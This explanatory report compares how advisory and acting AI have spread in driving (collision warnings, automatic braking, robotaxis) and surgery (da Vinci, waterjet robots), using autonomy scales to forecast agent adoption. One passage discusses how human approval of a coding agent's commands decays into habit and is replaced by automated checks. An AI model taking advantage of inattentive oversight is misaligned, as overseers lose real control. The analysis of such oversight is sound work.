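# Why AI that advises has spread faster than AI that acts, and what this predicts for AI agents

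## What counts as advising, what counts as acting, and how their spread is compared

Some AI systems give advice and others take action. A navigation app proposes a route and leaves a person to decide whether to drive it, while an emergency braking system applies the brakes itself. Companies have sold both kinds in driving, medicine, finance and software, and the two have often spread at different speeds. Advice led action by many years in surgery and driverless cars. But carmakers fitted automatic emergency braking almost as fast as the warnings that came before it. During 2025 and 2026, tools that write and run code overtook those that only suggest it.

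Firms are now deploying AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. If AI that advises usually spreads before AI that acts, and if the reasons for this (legal liability, trust, and whether mistakes can be reversed) also apply to agents, then the record of earlier systems can help predict how quickly agents will get real authority. Checking this requires a rule for sorting systems into those that advise and those that act, and a way to measure their spread. Both involve choices that can change the answer.

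### One test

A system counts as acting if its output changes something, such as a car's speed or a row in a database, without a person doing anything further. Otherwise, it counts as advising.

A collision warning and an automatic brake can use the same camera and software to detect the car in front. The warning helps only if the driver responds, while the automatic brake slows the car even if the driver does nothing.

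Displaying advice does not count as a change, because otherwise every alert would be an action. A system that carries out its plan unless somebody objects within, say, a minute is an acting system, because the plan goes ahead if nobody responds.

Regulators drew much the same line for decisions about people. In draft guidance quoted by the campaign group Privacy International (2017), the EU's data protection authorities contrasted two ways of deciding on a loan. In one, a person decides with the help of an automatically produced profile, and in the other, an algorithm decides and sends the applicant the result.

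The line between advising and acting matters because a wrong recommendation does no damage until somebody follows it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for organisations that run AI agents, defines five levels of permitted autonomy and places the line at the third. Below that level, a flawed output may influence a person's decision, but the agent takes no action itself. From the third level up, "failures become actions rather than advice".

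### Four grades of autonomy

Acting systems differ a good deal in how much room they leave a person, so two bins are too few. Four grades work better:

- A system *recommends* when a person carries out the result, as with the route on a phone's map.
- It *acts after approval* when it does the work itself but only once somebody agrees. A phone that installs an update when its owner taps "install" is an everyday case.
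- It *acts under supervision* when it proceeds without asking and a person can interrupt. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead belongs here.
- It *acts alone* when nobody is in a position to step in at the time. A spam filter moves messages to the junk folder while their recipient is asleep.

The spam filter has a high grade but low stakes, because anyone can fetch a message back from the junk folder. A bank transfer may be impossible to reverse even if two people approved it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the requirement for a person's approval as a feature of the design, and reversibility as a property of the action that does not depend on who authorised it.

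The second grade is hard to classify because the system only gives advice until the person taps to approve its proposal, and then it does the work itself. The better choice is to count such systems as acting, because they already have the access they need and often changing a setting is enough to move them to the third grade. Counting them as advisory gives later dates for the arrival of AI that acts, especially in software.

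### How the older scales line up

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The test above separates levels five and six of that scale. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and acts if there is no response.

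Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) then split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A collision warning covers the first two stages, a route planner the first three, and an automatic brake all four. In these terms, an advisory system leaves the last stage to a person, however much it does in the others.

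The best-known scale, from the engineering body SAE International, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full) by how much of the driving a system performs on a sustained basis, not by whether it advises or acts. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) therefore excludes warnings, which do none of the driving, and automatic emergency braking, which intervenes only for a moment. Choi's *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* lists both at Level 0. Either way, the scale doesn't separate the warning from the brake, the cleanest pair for comparing advice with action. A finding that Level 2 cars outsell Level 3 cars would also be no evidence that advice spreads faster, since both kinds steer and brake by themselves.

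*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most useful scale for AI agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that autonomy is a choice, it describes how an agent with the same model, tools and computer would handle the same request at each level. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator does the planning, while the agent offers search queries and summaries. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its share at any time. A consultant comments on plans and drafts but may have no way to take control. The agent contacts an approver only when it hits an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs approval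 for something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The term "approver" can be confused with the grade "acts after approval", in which the user approves everything. In this scheme, "approver" marks the second-highest level of autonomy because the user approves only exceptions.

| Grade | Sheridan and Verplank's levels | Driving level | Role of an AI agent's user |
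|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | 2–4 | none | operator |
| Acts after approval | 5 | none | operator, once the agent proposes actions of its own |
| Acts under supervision | 6 | 1–2 (3 is borderline) | collaborator, consultant (approver is borderline) |
| Acts alone | 7–10 | 4–5 | observer |

The fit is rough. An off-switch, for instance, makes for supervision only if someone is watching closely enough to use it.

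Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, covers a rival scheme by Morris and colleagues (2023), in which higher levels of autonomy become available as AI grows more capable. If capability sets autonomy, action trails advice because AI is not yet good enough at acting, and the gap should close as it improves. If autonomy is a design decision, makers, buyers or regulators can keep a capable system at a low level of autonomy for years, and liability, trust and reversibility would help explain why. Both are probably true in part. Feng and colleagues grant that capability influences autonomy, but they also point out that a fairly weak agent can run unattended on a narrow, simple task.

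### Cases that strain the test

If an employer's software ranks job applicants and its recruiters reject everyone below a cut-off without reading further, the software only advises by the test, because no rejection would go out without the recruiters. Data protection law, however, considers whether human involvement is meaningful. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines a decision without such involvement as solely automated. The ICO's study of hiring, *Recruitment rewired*, concluded that many employers with automated recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, some of them wrongly believe that their tools only support decisions. The EU's authorities had already warned organisations against "fabricating human involvement" in 2017.

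The mechanism is still the better criterion for measuring spread, because sales figures and surveys record what a product can do but rarely how carefully people considered its advice before accepting it. Classifying systems by mechanism does make the lead of advice over action look larger than it is, because some systems counted as advisory in effect make the decision.

Reflex approval raises the same problem one grade up. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked permission before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users stop paying close attention after enough of these requests. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. An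 experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. The researchers swapped one prompt for a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

These figures call for some caution, because the testers were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic was using the figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which it made the default on several plans in August 2026. But the company also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so people do seem to exercise judgement when the question is large and infrequent. An agent whose user approves every small step by habit is formally at the second grade but in practice close to the third, and a change of default is enough to move it there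 formally.

Credit scores are harder to classify because the answer depends on where one system ends and the next begins. The German company SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and passes the score to banks. If a loan officer weighs the score, it is advice, but if the bank's software reads it and declines the application, the score and the software together form an acting system. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice instead ruled that the score is itself an automated decision in so far as banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (CJEU, 2023). An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on the German court's description of lenders as drawing "strongly" on the scores. The same score can therefore be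 a decision or advice in law, depending on how banks use it.

Some surgical robots do the cutting but only copy the surgeon's hand movements. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, puts these machines at Level 0, no autonomy, because their instruments exactly replicate the surgeon's movements at the controls. The test used here gives the same result, since the robot stops when the surgeon's hands stop. The robot also recommends nothing, so it counts as a tool, neither advising nor acting. Including it among acting systems would make surgery look like a field where action spread early.

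### Measuring spread

Penetration is the share of new products, firms or people that have a technology, whether or not they use it. Actual use is how much they use it, measured in hours, trips or transactions. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population once it exists as a product.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish invention (a new method, such as the large language model), innovation (a product that people can use) and diffusion (the spread of its use). Each stage moves at its own pace, and even a brilliant prototype has not diffused at all while it remains in the laboratory.

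The adoption lag is the time between the advisory version and the acting version reaching the same penetration. Write $T_{adv}(p)$ and $T_{act}(p)$ for the dates at which the two versions reach a share $p$ of the market. The lag is

$$L(p) = T_{act}(p) - T_{adv}(p).$$

Each date is a launch date $S$ plus the time $D(p)$ from launch to that share, so the lag has two parts:

$$L(p) = (S_{act} - S_{adv}) + (D_{act}(p) - D_{adv}(p)).$$

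As an invented example, a warning goes on sale in 2010 and reaches half of new cars in 2018, while the matching brake goes on sale in 2014 and reaches half in 2020. The lag is two years, because the brake started four years later but took two years less to reach half. Measuring both from 2010 would show that advice came first but hide that action spread faster. The lag can also change with the share $p$, and it is negative where the acting version reached $p$ first. If the acting version has not yet reached $p$, the data give only a minimum for the lag.

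In a well-known comparison, generative AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Both counts reasonably start at a product launch, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that PCs were expensive and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each technology.

The choice of denominator distorts the comparison even more. In August 2024, that same 40% of adults corresponded to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours, because most people used the tools infrequently. Use has grown since then, but the gap between the two measures is still a reason for caution. Advisory tools tend to be measured by how many people have them, and agents by how much work they do, such as the share of code they write. Comparing these figures gives a meaningless lag. Similarly, the share of new cars with a feature runs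 years ahead of the share of all cars on the road that have it.

A third mistake is to assume that a product arrived slowly because people were reluctant to use it, when it was only hard to build. Driverless cars took over two decades to develop, while AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay explains that cars had to learn on real roads, where safety limited how far engineers could scale up each round of testing. Such a long development time shows little about whether buyers, insurers or regulators prefer AI that advises.

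The formula puts the wait for a product in the first bracket and the spread after launch in the second, which helps to separate engineering difficulty from reluctance but does not fully separate them. The driverless car was hard to build partly because of the standard it had to meet with nobody at the wheel to correct it, and it had to meet that standard because it acts rather than advises. The best evidence therefore comes from pairs in which the advising and acting versions use nearly the same technology, such as a collision warning and an automatic brake, because difficulty can explain little of the gap between them.

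## Driving: warnings, automatic braking and cars without drivers

Carmakers sell features that warn drivers of a danger and features that respond to the same danger themselves, often on the same car. One feature warns of a collision, and another brakes automatically. Similarly, one buzzes the steering wheel when the car drifts across a lane marking, and another steers it back. These pairs give the cleanest comparison between AI that advises and AI that acts, because the two features can share much of their technology.

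The best count of driver assistance systems in US vehicles comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers share data with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) covers about 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, with the 2023 data ending in July. Nine manufacturers with about 80% of the US market supplied the data. Tesla is not among them. The figures show how many vehicles have each system, not how much drivers use it.

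### How far the warnings led

In model year 2015, 12.8% of the vehicles had a forward collision warning and 4% had automatic emergency braking. By 2023 both were at 94%. Lane departure warnings rose from 12.6% to 92.5%, and lane keeping, which steers briefly to hold the car in its lane, rose from 1.4% to 86.3%. Blind spot warnings rose from 25.1% to 73.3%. Blind spot intervention, which briefly brakes or steers if the driver starts to move into an occupied lane, rose from zero to 26.2%.

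The adoption lag at 25% penetration puts these pairs on one scale. PARTS published one share for each model year, so the date has to come from a straight line between the two years on either side of 25%. If a feature had a share $s_0$ in year $y$ and $s_1$ in the year after, it passed 25% at

$$T(25) = y + \frac{25 - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}.$$

Collision warnings rose from 15.3% in model year 2016 to 27.8% in 2017, while automatic braking rose from 8.7% to 25.3%. By linear interpolation, warnings reached 25% at 2016.78 and automatic braking at 2016.98, a lag of 0.2 model years.

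By linear interpolation between model years, lane departure warnings passed 25% at 2016.54 and lane keeping at 2017.03, a lag of 0.5 model years. Blind spot warnings had already passed 25% in 2015, when the data begin. Blind spot intervention reached 25% at 2022.76, so the lag is at least 7.7 model years and probably longer.

The same sum works for warnings and braking for pedestrians, and for a threshold of 50%:

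| Danger | Warning passed 25% | Intervention passed 25% | Lag at 25% (model years) | Lag at 50% (model years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 2016.78 | 2016.98 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian ahead | 2017.50 | 2017.54 | under 0.1 | 0 |
| Drifting out of the lane | 2016.54 | 2017.03 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Vehicle in the blind spot | 2015 or earlier | 2022.76 | at least 7.7 | at least 4.4 |

Yearly data cannot reliably measure a lag of ten weeks, so the braking figures support only "well under a year". The lag also depends on the penetration level at which it is measured. At 10%, automatic braking trailed collision warnings by at least a year (warnings had passed 10% before the data begin, so the exact lag is unknown). The lag between lane warnings and lane steering instead grew with penetration, reaching about 1.7 model years at 75%, as some carmakers kept fitting the warning without the steering.

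PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) notes that every vehicle with automatic braking in its data also had the collision warning. A car that brakes therefore counts towards both features, so the lag can never be negative, however much carmakers favour braking. Subtracting one count from the other gives the number of cars that only warn, which fell from about 1.02 million in model year 2015 to 4,989 in 2023 as the warning became part of the braking system. Cars that brake already outnumbered cars that only warn in model year 2016, by 8.7% to 6.6%.

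### Why the lags differ

PARTS credits a 2016 agreement with a large part in the quick spread of automatic braking. In it, 20 carmakers with 99% of US light vehicle sales promised to make the technology standard. NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, brokered the agreement, which required both a warning and automatic braking. According to Mueller's IIHS overview, *Advanced driver assistance*, all 20 companies affirmed by the 2023 deadline that at least 95% of their lighter vehicles had the technology, and they completed the last phase, for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, in 2026.

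Later, in 2024, NHTSA finalised a rule requiring nearly all new light vehicles to have automatic braking by September 2029. It has since sought to delay the deadline to 2031. By then, nearly all new light vehicles will have had automatic braking for years.

The agreement can't be the whole explanation, though, because lane keeping spread almost as fast without one. Between 2015 and 2019, lane keeping rose from 1.4% to 49.6% and automatic braking from 4% to 56.3%. Blind spot intervention spread more slowly, from 3.4% in 2019 to 26.2% in 2023. Lane keeping may have spread quickly because it can share a forward-facing camera with automatic braking. Blind spot intervention needs sensors that face sideways and backwards.

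Part of the blind spot lag comes from launch dates rather than the speed of spread, because intervention does not appear in the data until model year 2019, at least four years after the warning went on sale. The warning also spread slowly, going from the most common feature in the set in 2015 to being overtaken by automatic braking by 2019. The benefit is smaller too. Mueller puts the cut in lane-change crashes at 14%.

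Another reason may be that blind spot intervention has to overrule a decision, because a driver who changes lanes is steering on purpose. Automatic braking acts when the driver has done nothing, and lane keeping corrects a drift the driver did not intend. Carmakers could reasonably be slower to build a system that overrules drivers, and drivers slower to accept it. The PARTS data cannot be used to test this explanation.

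These explanations all concern what companies chose to install. By 2023 almost no buyer in this market could choose a collision warning without automatic braking, so we can learn little from sales figures about which of the two buyers would have preferred. What drivers do with the features once they own them is better evidence of their preferences.

### What drivers leave switched on

Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, looked at more than 2,000 cars that owners brought in for service at dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023. They checked whether systems that keep their last setting after a restart were on. Automatic braking was on in 93% of the cars, and in at least 86% of each manufacturer's cars. Lane systems were on in 87% and visual speed warnings in 71%, but drivers kept audible speed warnings on in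 only 14% of the cars that had them.

So drivers left on systems that can brake by themselves far more often than systems that only chime. Lane systems that steer were also on more often than those that only warn. In a similar study eight years earlier, warning-only systems were the most common type of lane system and the least likely to be on, and 51% of all lane systems were on, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024). In the 2023 cars, 76% had the steering function on, and another 11% had the steering off but the warning on.

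The direct comparison for 2023 is weaker than it looks because Mueller's 57% activation rate for cars whose lane system could only warn comes from roughly two dozen cars, about 1% of the sample. Activation also varied with design. Drivers were more likely to have a lane system on if they had to go into a settings menu to turn it off, or if it vibrated the wheel or seat instead of beeping. Some of the 93% for braking is also inertia, since drivers who have never thought about the setting count as users.

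Even so, a simple explanation fits the pattern. A warning takes some of the driver's attention every time it goes off, even when it is wrong or the driver already knows about the danger. Emergency braking does nothing for months at a time. For a rare event, a system that acts can therefore be less intrusive than one that warns.

Automatic braking also prevents more crashes than a warning alone. Mueller cites a 2017 study by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, in which a collision warning cut rear-end crashes by 27%, while a warning with automatic braking, using the same sensors, cut them by about half. The difference is partly because drivers have little time to respond to a warning in an emergency. When a crash still happens, automatic braking tends to make it slower. In a pair of IIHS demonstrations, a car that hit a stationary one at 25 mph did about $28,000 of damage. When automatic braking slowed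 the car to 12 mph before impact, the damage was $5,700.

In its 2026 analysis, PARTS found that cars with automatic braking were in rear-end crashes more often than expected on curves, on wintry roads and with older drivers. This is an association in police reports, which do not record whether the system was on. It suggests that automatic braking works less well in these situations, but it does not contradict the overall benefit.

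### Cars that drive while the driver watches

Emergency systems step in for a second or two. Partial automation (SAE Level 2) combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car ahead, with lane centring. It steers, brakes and accelerates continuously while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over, so among the four grades it counts as acting under supervision.

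Adaptive cruise control went from 4.7% of new vehicles in 2015 to 68.2% in 2023 in the PARTS figures, and lane centring went from 0.8% to 53.9%. Systems combining the two rose from zero in 2016 to 33.8% in 2023. For continuous control, the market went straight to systems that act, because a voice telling the driver to steer slightly left, then slightly right, would be useless.

Carmakers introduced partial automation without evidence that it makes cars safer. IIHS (2024) reported on several years of crash and insurance records for BMW and Nissan cars. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found that 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding partial automation did not reduce these claims further.

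Cicchino then studied police reports for the same cars. Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, while those with only the warning and the brake had 49% fewer. Headlights or the kind of driver who buys the package probably explain the difference. Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights, and their advantage was greatest in the dark. The advantage was also the same on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use partial automation, as on the fast roads it is built for. Cicchino found no significant effect on lane departure crashes in the BMWs. These cars were five to eleven years old by then, and newer systems may do better.

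IIHS's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to power windows. For the sake of comfort, buyers accepted a machine that steers at motorway speed, with no proof of safety. This is a problem for the idea that people hold back from machines that act. But the driver stays responsible throughout, so the question of who pays after a crash has changed little. Owners also use partial automation less than its penetration figures suggest, since IIHS found that most switch it on only occasionally.

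Supervising a system gets harder as it gets better. Drivers disengage when the car does most of the work, and Mueller cites studies in which people who trusted the system too much failed to step in even when they could see the hazard. In 2024, IIHS began rating the safeguards in these cars, such as driver monitoring.

The next step up is Level 3, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions. The driver may stop watching but must take over when alerted. Mercedes-Benz was the first to offer Level 3 to US buyers, in model year 2024. A paper for the California State Assembly lists only one company with a state permit to deploy it. Nobody has yet sold Level 3 in numbers close to those of Level 2, which also acts but requires the driver to keep watching.

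### Driverless taxis

Private buyers cannot get a car that drives with nobody watching. In the US, such cars exist only in commercial fleets, as taxis or for freight and deliveries. Their share of new cars sold, the measure PARTS uses, is zero, a decade after collision warnings passed 25%. Engineering difficulty accounts for an unknown part of this lag.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest US robotaxi service. It began carrying passengers without a driver around Phoenix in October 2020. It gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 by late March 2026, according to Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Weekly rides therefore doubled roughly every seven months. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the year before, according to its *Accelerating our global growth*.

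Waymo's official figure for weekly rides then stopped rising. In its review of the year, Waymo (2025) had said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Alphabet gave no weekly figure with its results in July or October, and on 17 November a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million", according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. The site considers a million rides a week by the end of 2026 highly improbable and expects the next official figure to be around 650,000. The service has still grown in other respects. FutureSearch counts 15 cities, 4,488 vehicles and about 6 million driverless miles a week in November, up from 3.9 million in the second quarter.

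California requires companies to report rides, so Waymo's own numbers can be checked. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, up 50% from a year earlier but only 8% from the spring. The cars had no rider for 47.9% of their miles.

Waymo's half a million rides a week is a lot for driverless cars but a very small share of US travel. If each of roughly 340 million Americans made just one trip a day, they would make about 2.4 billion a week, and Waymo's share would be about 0.02%. People travel more than that, so the true share is lower. Ride-hailing is a fairer comparison. Donnelly (2025), in *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California*, puts Uber and Lyft together at 300 to 320 million trips a year in the state, or about 6 million a week. Waymo's California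 rides come to about 6% of that.

Other US services are much smaller than Waymo's. Tesla launched in Austin in mid-2025 with a human supervisor in the front seat, and on 22 January 2026 it began offering rides without one in "a few" of its cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). In June, Electrek (2026) counted about 20 vehicles in the whole Austin area. By July, Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised, which Waymo's fleet covered in less than half a day in November. Amazon's Zoox and the start-up Nuro also run driverless vehicles, and Chinese companies such as Baidu have driverless taxis, so the worldwide total is larger than Waymo's.

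### Safer on average, and still restricted

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. An IIHS study that Mueller describes compared them with human drivers in the same cities and years, and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind drivers report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The analysis is independent, but it uses mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Waymo's own analysis, which used a different method, found 82% fewer injury crashes over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

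Tesla's robotaxis have not yet driven enough unsupervised miles for this comparison. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports that the company's head of AI told investors its fleet had had "zero notable incidents". Waymo's figures imply that human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 1.4 per 380,000 miles. At that rate, a human driver would have roughly a one in four chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

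Waymo's cars drive themselves, but the service also needs remote staff to help them out of difficulty. These staff assisted its California cars 161,824 times between July and September, about four times for every hundred rides. Hubbard notes that the rate per mile did not fall from the quarter before, so the amount of help grows with the fleet.

A good average safety record has not protected these services from losing permission to operate. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company and Waymo's main rival in the city. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, and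 the company soon halted its driverless cars across the country. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The crash began Cruise's downfall, but the DMV also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, since its staff had not made clear to officials that the car dragged the woman after the first impact. If Cruise had been open about this, it might have kept its permits or got them back sooner. Public fear of driverless cars probably made the regulator's decision easier.

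Waymo's trouble in 2026 was different because nobody got hurt. Its cars kept driving into closed construction zones on freeways. In May it paused freeway rides across the US to update its software, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after more than a dozen such incidents (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It resumed freeway rides at the end of July. The pause reduced rides in California to an average of about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June.

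On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in the state from 11 November because the intrusions had recurred after the earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other cities too, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

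When a human driver enters a construction zone by mistake, that driver gets a ticket and other drivers carry on. Waymo's cars all run the company's software, so a fault in one is probably present in thousands, and a regulator has good reason to stop them all at once. The spread of a driverless service can therefore reverse within days, which is hard to imagine for a warning light. California restricted Waymo less than it had restricted Cruise. It barred Waymo from freeways until the company can show that it has fixed the problem, but let it keep operating on city streets.

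## Surgery and medicine: software that reads and robots that cut

Advice and action are harder to compare in surgery than in cars, where one system warns of a collision and another brakes. Reports on "robotic surgery" and "medical AI" mix three kinds of product. Some software only advises, for example by marking a suspicious spot on a scan for a doctor to judge. Some robots copy a surgeon's hand movements. Others carry out a step themselves, such as cutting tissue along an outline the surgeon has drawn. The copying robots are the best known and have the most impressive figures, but they are the least useful for predicting how AI that acts will spread.

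### Robots that copy the surgeon

The dominant surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the Californian company Intuitive. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified view of the inside of the body and moves hand controls, and the robot's arms repeat the movements with small instruments. Surgeons did more than 3.1 million da Vinci operations in 2025, according to Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026). Intuitive (2026) told investors that it had 11,710 machines installed on 30 June 2026, 12% more than a year earlier. In the third quarter it placed another 546, and surgeons averaged more than 10,000 operations a day (24/7 Wall St., *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026*, 2026).

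These robots only copy the surgeon's movements, so their adoption is not evidence about AI that acts. Hospitals buy them for the small incisions and dexterity they allow. The figures do rule out one explanation for the scarcity of surgical AI that acts, which is that hospitals and patients won't accept a robot in the operating theatre. The installed robots may also help such AI spread later, because a company selling software for a surgical subtask could in principle load it onto arms that thousands of hospitals already own. The software would then spread faster than a new machine could.

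### What the cleared robots do by themselves

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to clear a surgical robot before a company can sell it. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, found 49 in the agency's databases for 2015 to 2023. They graded each from Level 1, where the robot only assists, to Level 5, where it operates without a human. (The scale by Attanasio and colleagues, described earlier, puts the copying robots at Level 0.) Forty-two of the 49 robots (86%) were at Level 1, four were at Level 2 and three (6%) were at Level 3, conditional autonomy, in which the robot performs a whole task while a surgeon oversees it. The FDA recognised machine learning in only two, though more manufacturers advertised it.

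A count of clearances shows what companies offer, not what surgeons use, because a robot used in only one hospital counts as much as the da Vinci.

Research was even further from patients. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* (Vasey, Lippert and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 129 studies, published between 2010 and May 2022, of AI for use during robotic operations. Three quarters described assistance, 23% automated a task, and two studies reached conditional autonomy. None of the 129 studies involved patients. Ninety percent used simulation or inorganic material such as plastic models, and only four studies used live pigs.

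Still, machines have been acting on patients for decades. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) lists several examples. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Some orthopaedic robots mill bone in the same way once the surgeon has approved a plan. An implanted defibrillator senses a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock with no clinician present. Insulin pumps that adjust their own dose every few minutes, which the FDA first approved in 2016, also act without a clinician present.

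Gumbs and colleagues put the eye lasers at Level 4, but *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review, reports that no Level 4 or 5 device is in clinical use. The disagreement is mostly about whether a laser counts as a surgical robot and whether a machine that follows an approved plan counts as highly autonomous. On the four-grade scale used here, the lasers and bone mills act under supervision, and the defibrillator acts alone.

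So medicine was early to accept machines that act where engineers could specify in advance what they should do. The claim that advice spreads faster than action is false for heart rhythms, because a warning is useless to a patient who is about to lose consciousness. It holds much better for systems that learn from data and have to interpret unfamiliar tissue.

### Waterjet surgery: the surgeon plans and the machine cuts

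The clearest recent case of a cutting robot in ordinary use treats an enlarged prostate, which can block the flow of urine. PROCEPT BioRobotics sells two versions, the older AquaBeam and the newer Hydros. An operation goes as follows:

1. The surgeon passes a handpiece with a nozzle through the urethra into the prostate and places an ultrasound probe in the rectum.
2. On the ultrasound picture the surgeon marks the tissue to remove and the parts to spare. On the Hydros, AI software helps to identify the anatomy and proposes a plan, which the surgeon accepts or changes.
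3. The machine turns the outline into a path for the nozzle and a strength for the jet at each point.
4. The surgeon presses a foot pedal. A motor moves the nozzle while a fast jet of salt water cuts to the planned depth, usually for a few minutes. The surgeon watches on ultrasound and can stop the jet.
5. The surgeon controls the bleeding.

The FDA's latest clearance summary for the AquaBeam (2026) lists the parts that make this possible, including the motor, the planning unit and the pedal. The machine does the cutting, so it counts as acting under supervision. But the AI in the Hydros only makes recommendations, and the cutting follows a fixed program. The product supports both sides of the argument, because surgeons have accepted a machine that cuts, while the company has so far used AI for advice.

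| Period | US systems at the end | US procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 505 | about 27,700 |
| 2025 | 718 | about 43,300 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 765 | about 12,200 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 816 | about 13,100 |

These numbers come from the quarterly table in PROCEPT BioRobotics' *Form 8-K* (2026). Procedures rose 56% in 2025, but growth has since slowed. In April, PROCEPT BioRobotics (2026) expected 39% to 48% more procedures this year, which would have meant at least 60,000. In August it lowered the forecast to between 54,000 and 56,000. By November it expected about 54,000, according to Hupp (2026) in *PROCEPT BioRobotics (NASDAQ:PRCT) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results*, after third-quarter procedures rose 22% from a year earlier.

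The number of machines in hospitals has grown faster than the number of procedures. Dividing each quarter's procedures by the average number of systems gives about 19 per system in the second quarter of 2025 and under 17 a year later. The company attributes the decline to weaker use of the older AquaBeam as surgeons move to the Hydros. Hospitals that own a Hydros do over 35% more procedures, but the AI planning may explain little of that gap, because busy hospitals are more likely to buy the new model.

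Surgeons do as many operations with the da Vinci in six days as US surgeons will do with the waterjet this year. This comparison exaggerates the difference in acceptance, because the da Vinci works in many parts of the body and the waterjet in only one. Still, the waterjet remains a niche product in a single specialty nine years after the FDA first authorised it in 2017.

### Eight pig gallbladders

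A learned system has a harder task than following an outline, because soft tissue moves and every patient is different. The strongest demonstration so far is *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Johns Hopkins University and partner institutions. A robot performed one phase of gallbladder removal on gallbladders taken from pigs, clipping and cutting the two tubes that connect the organ to the body. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders that were not in its training data, with no human intervention.

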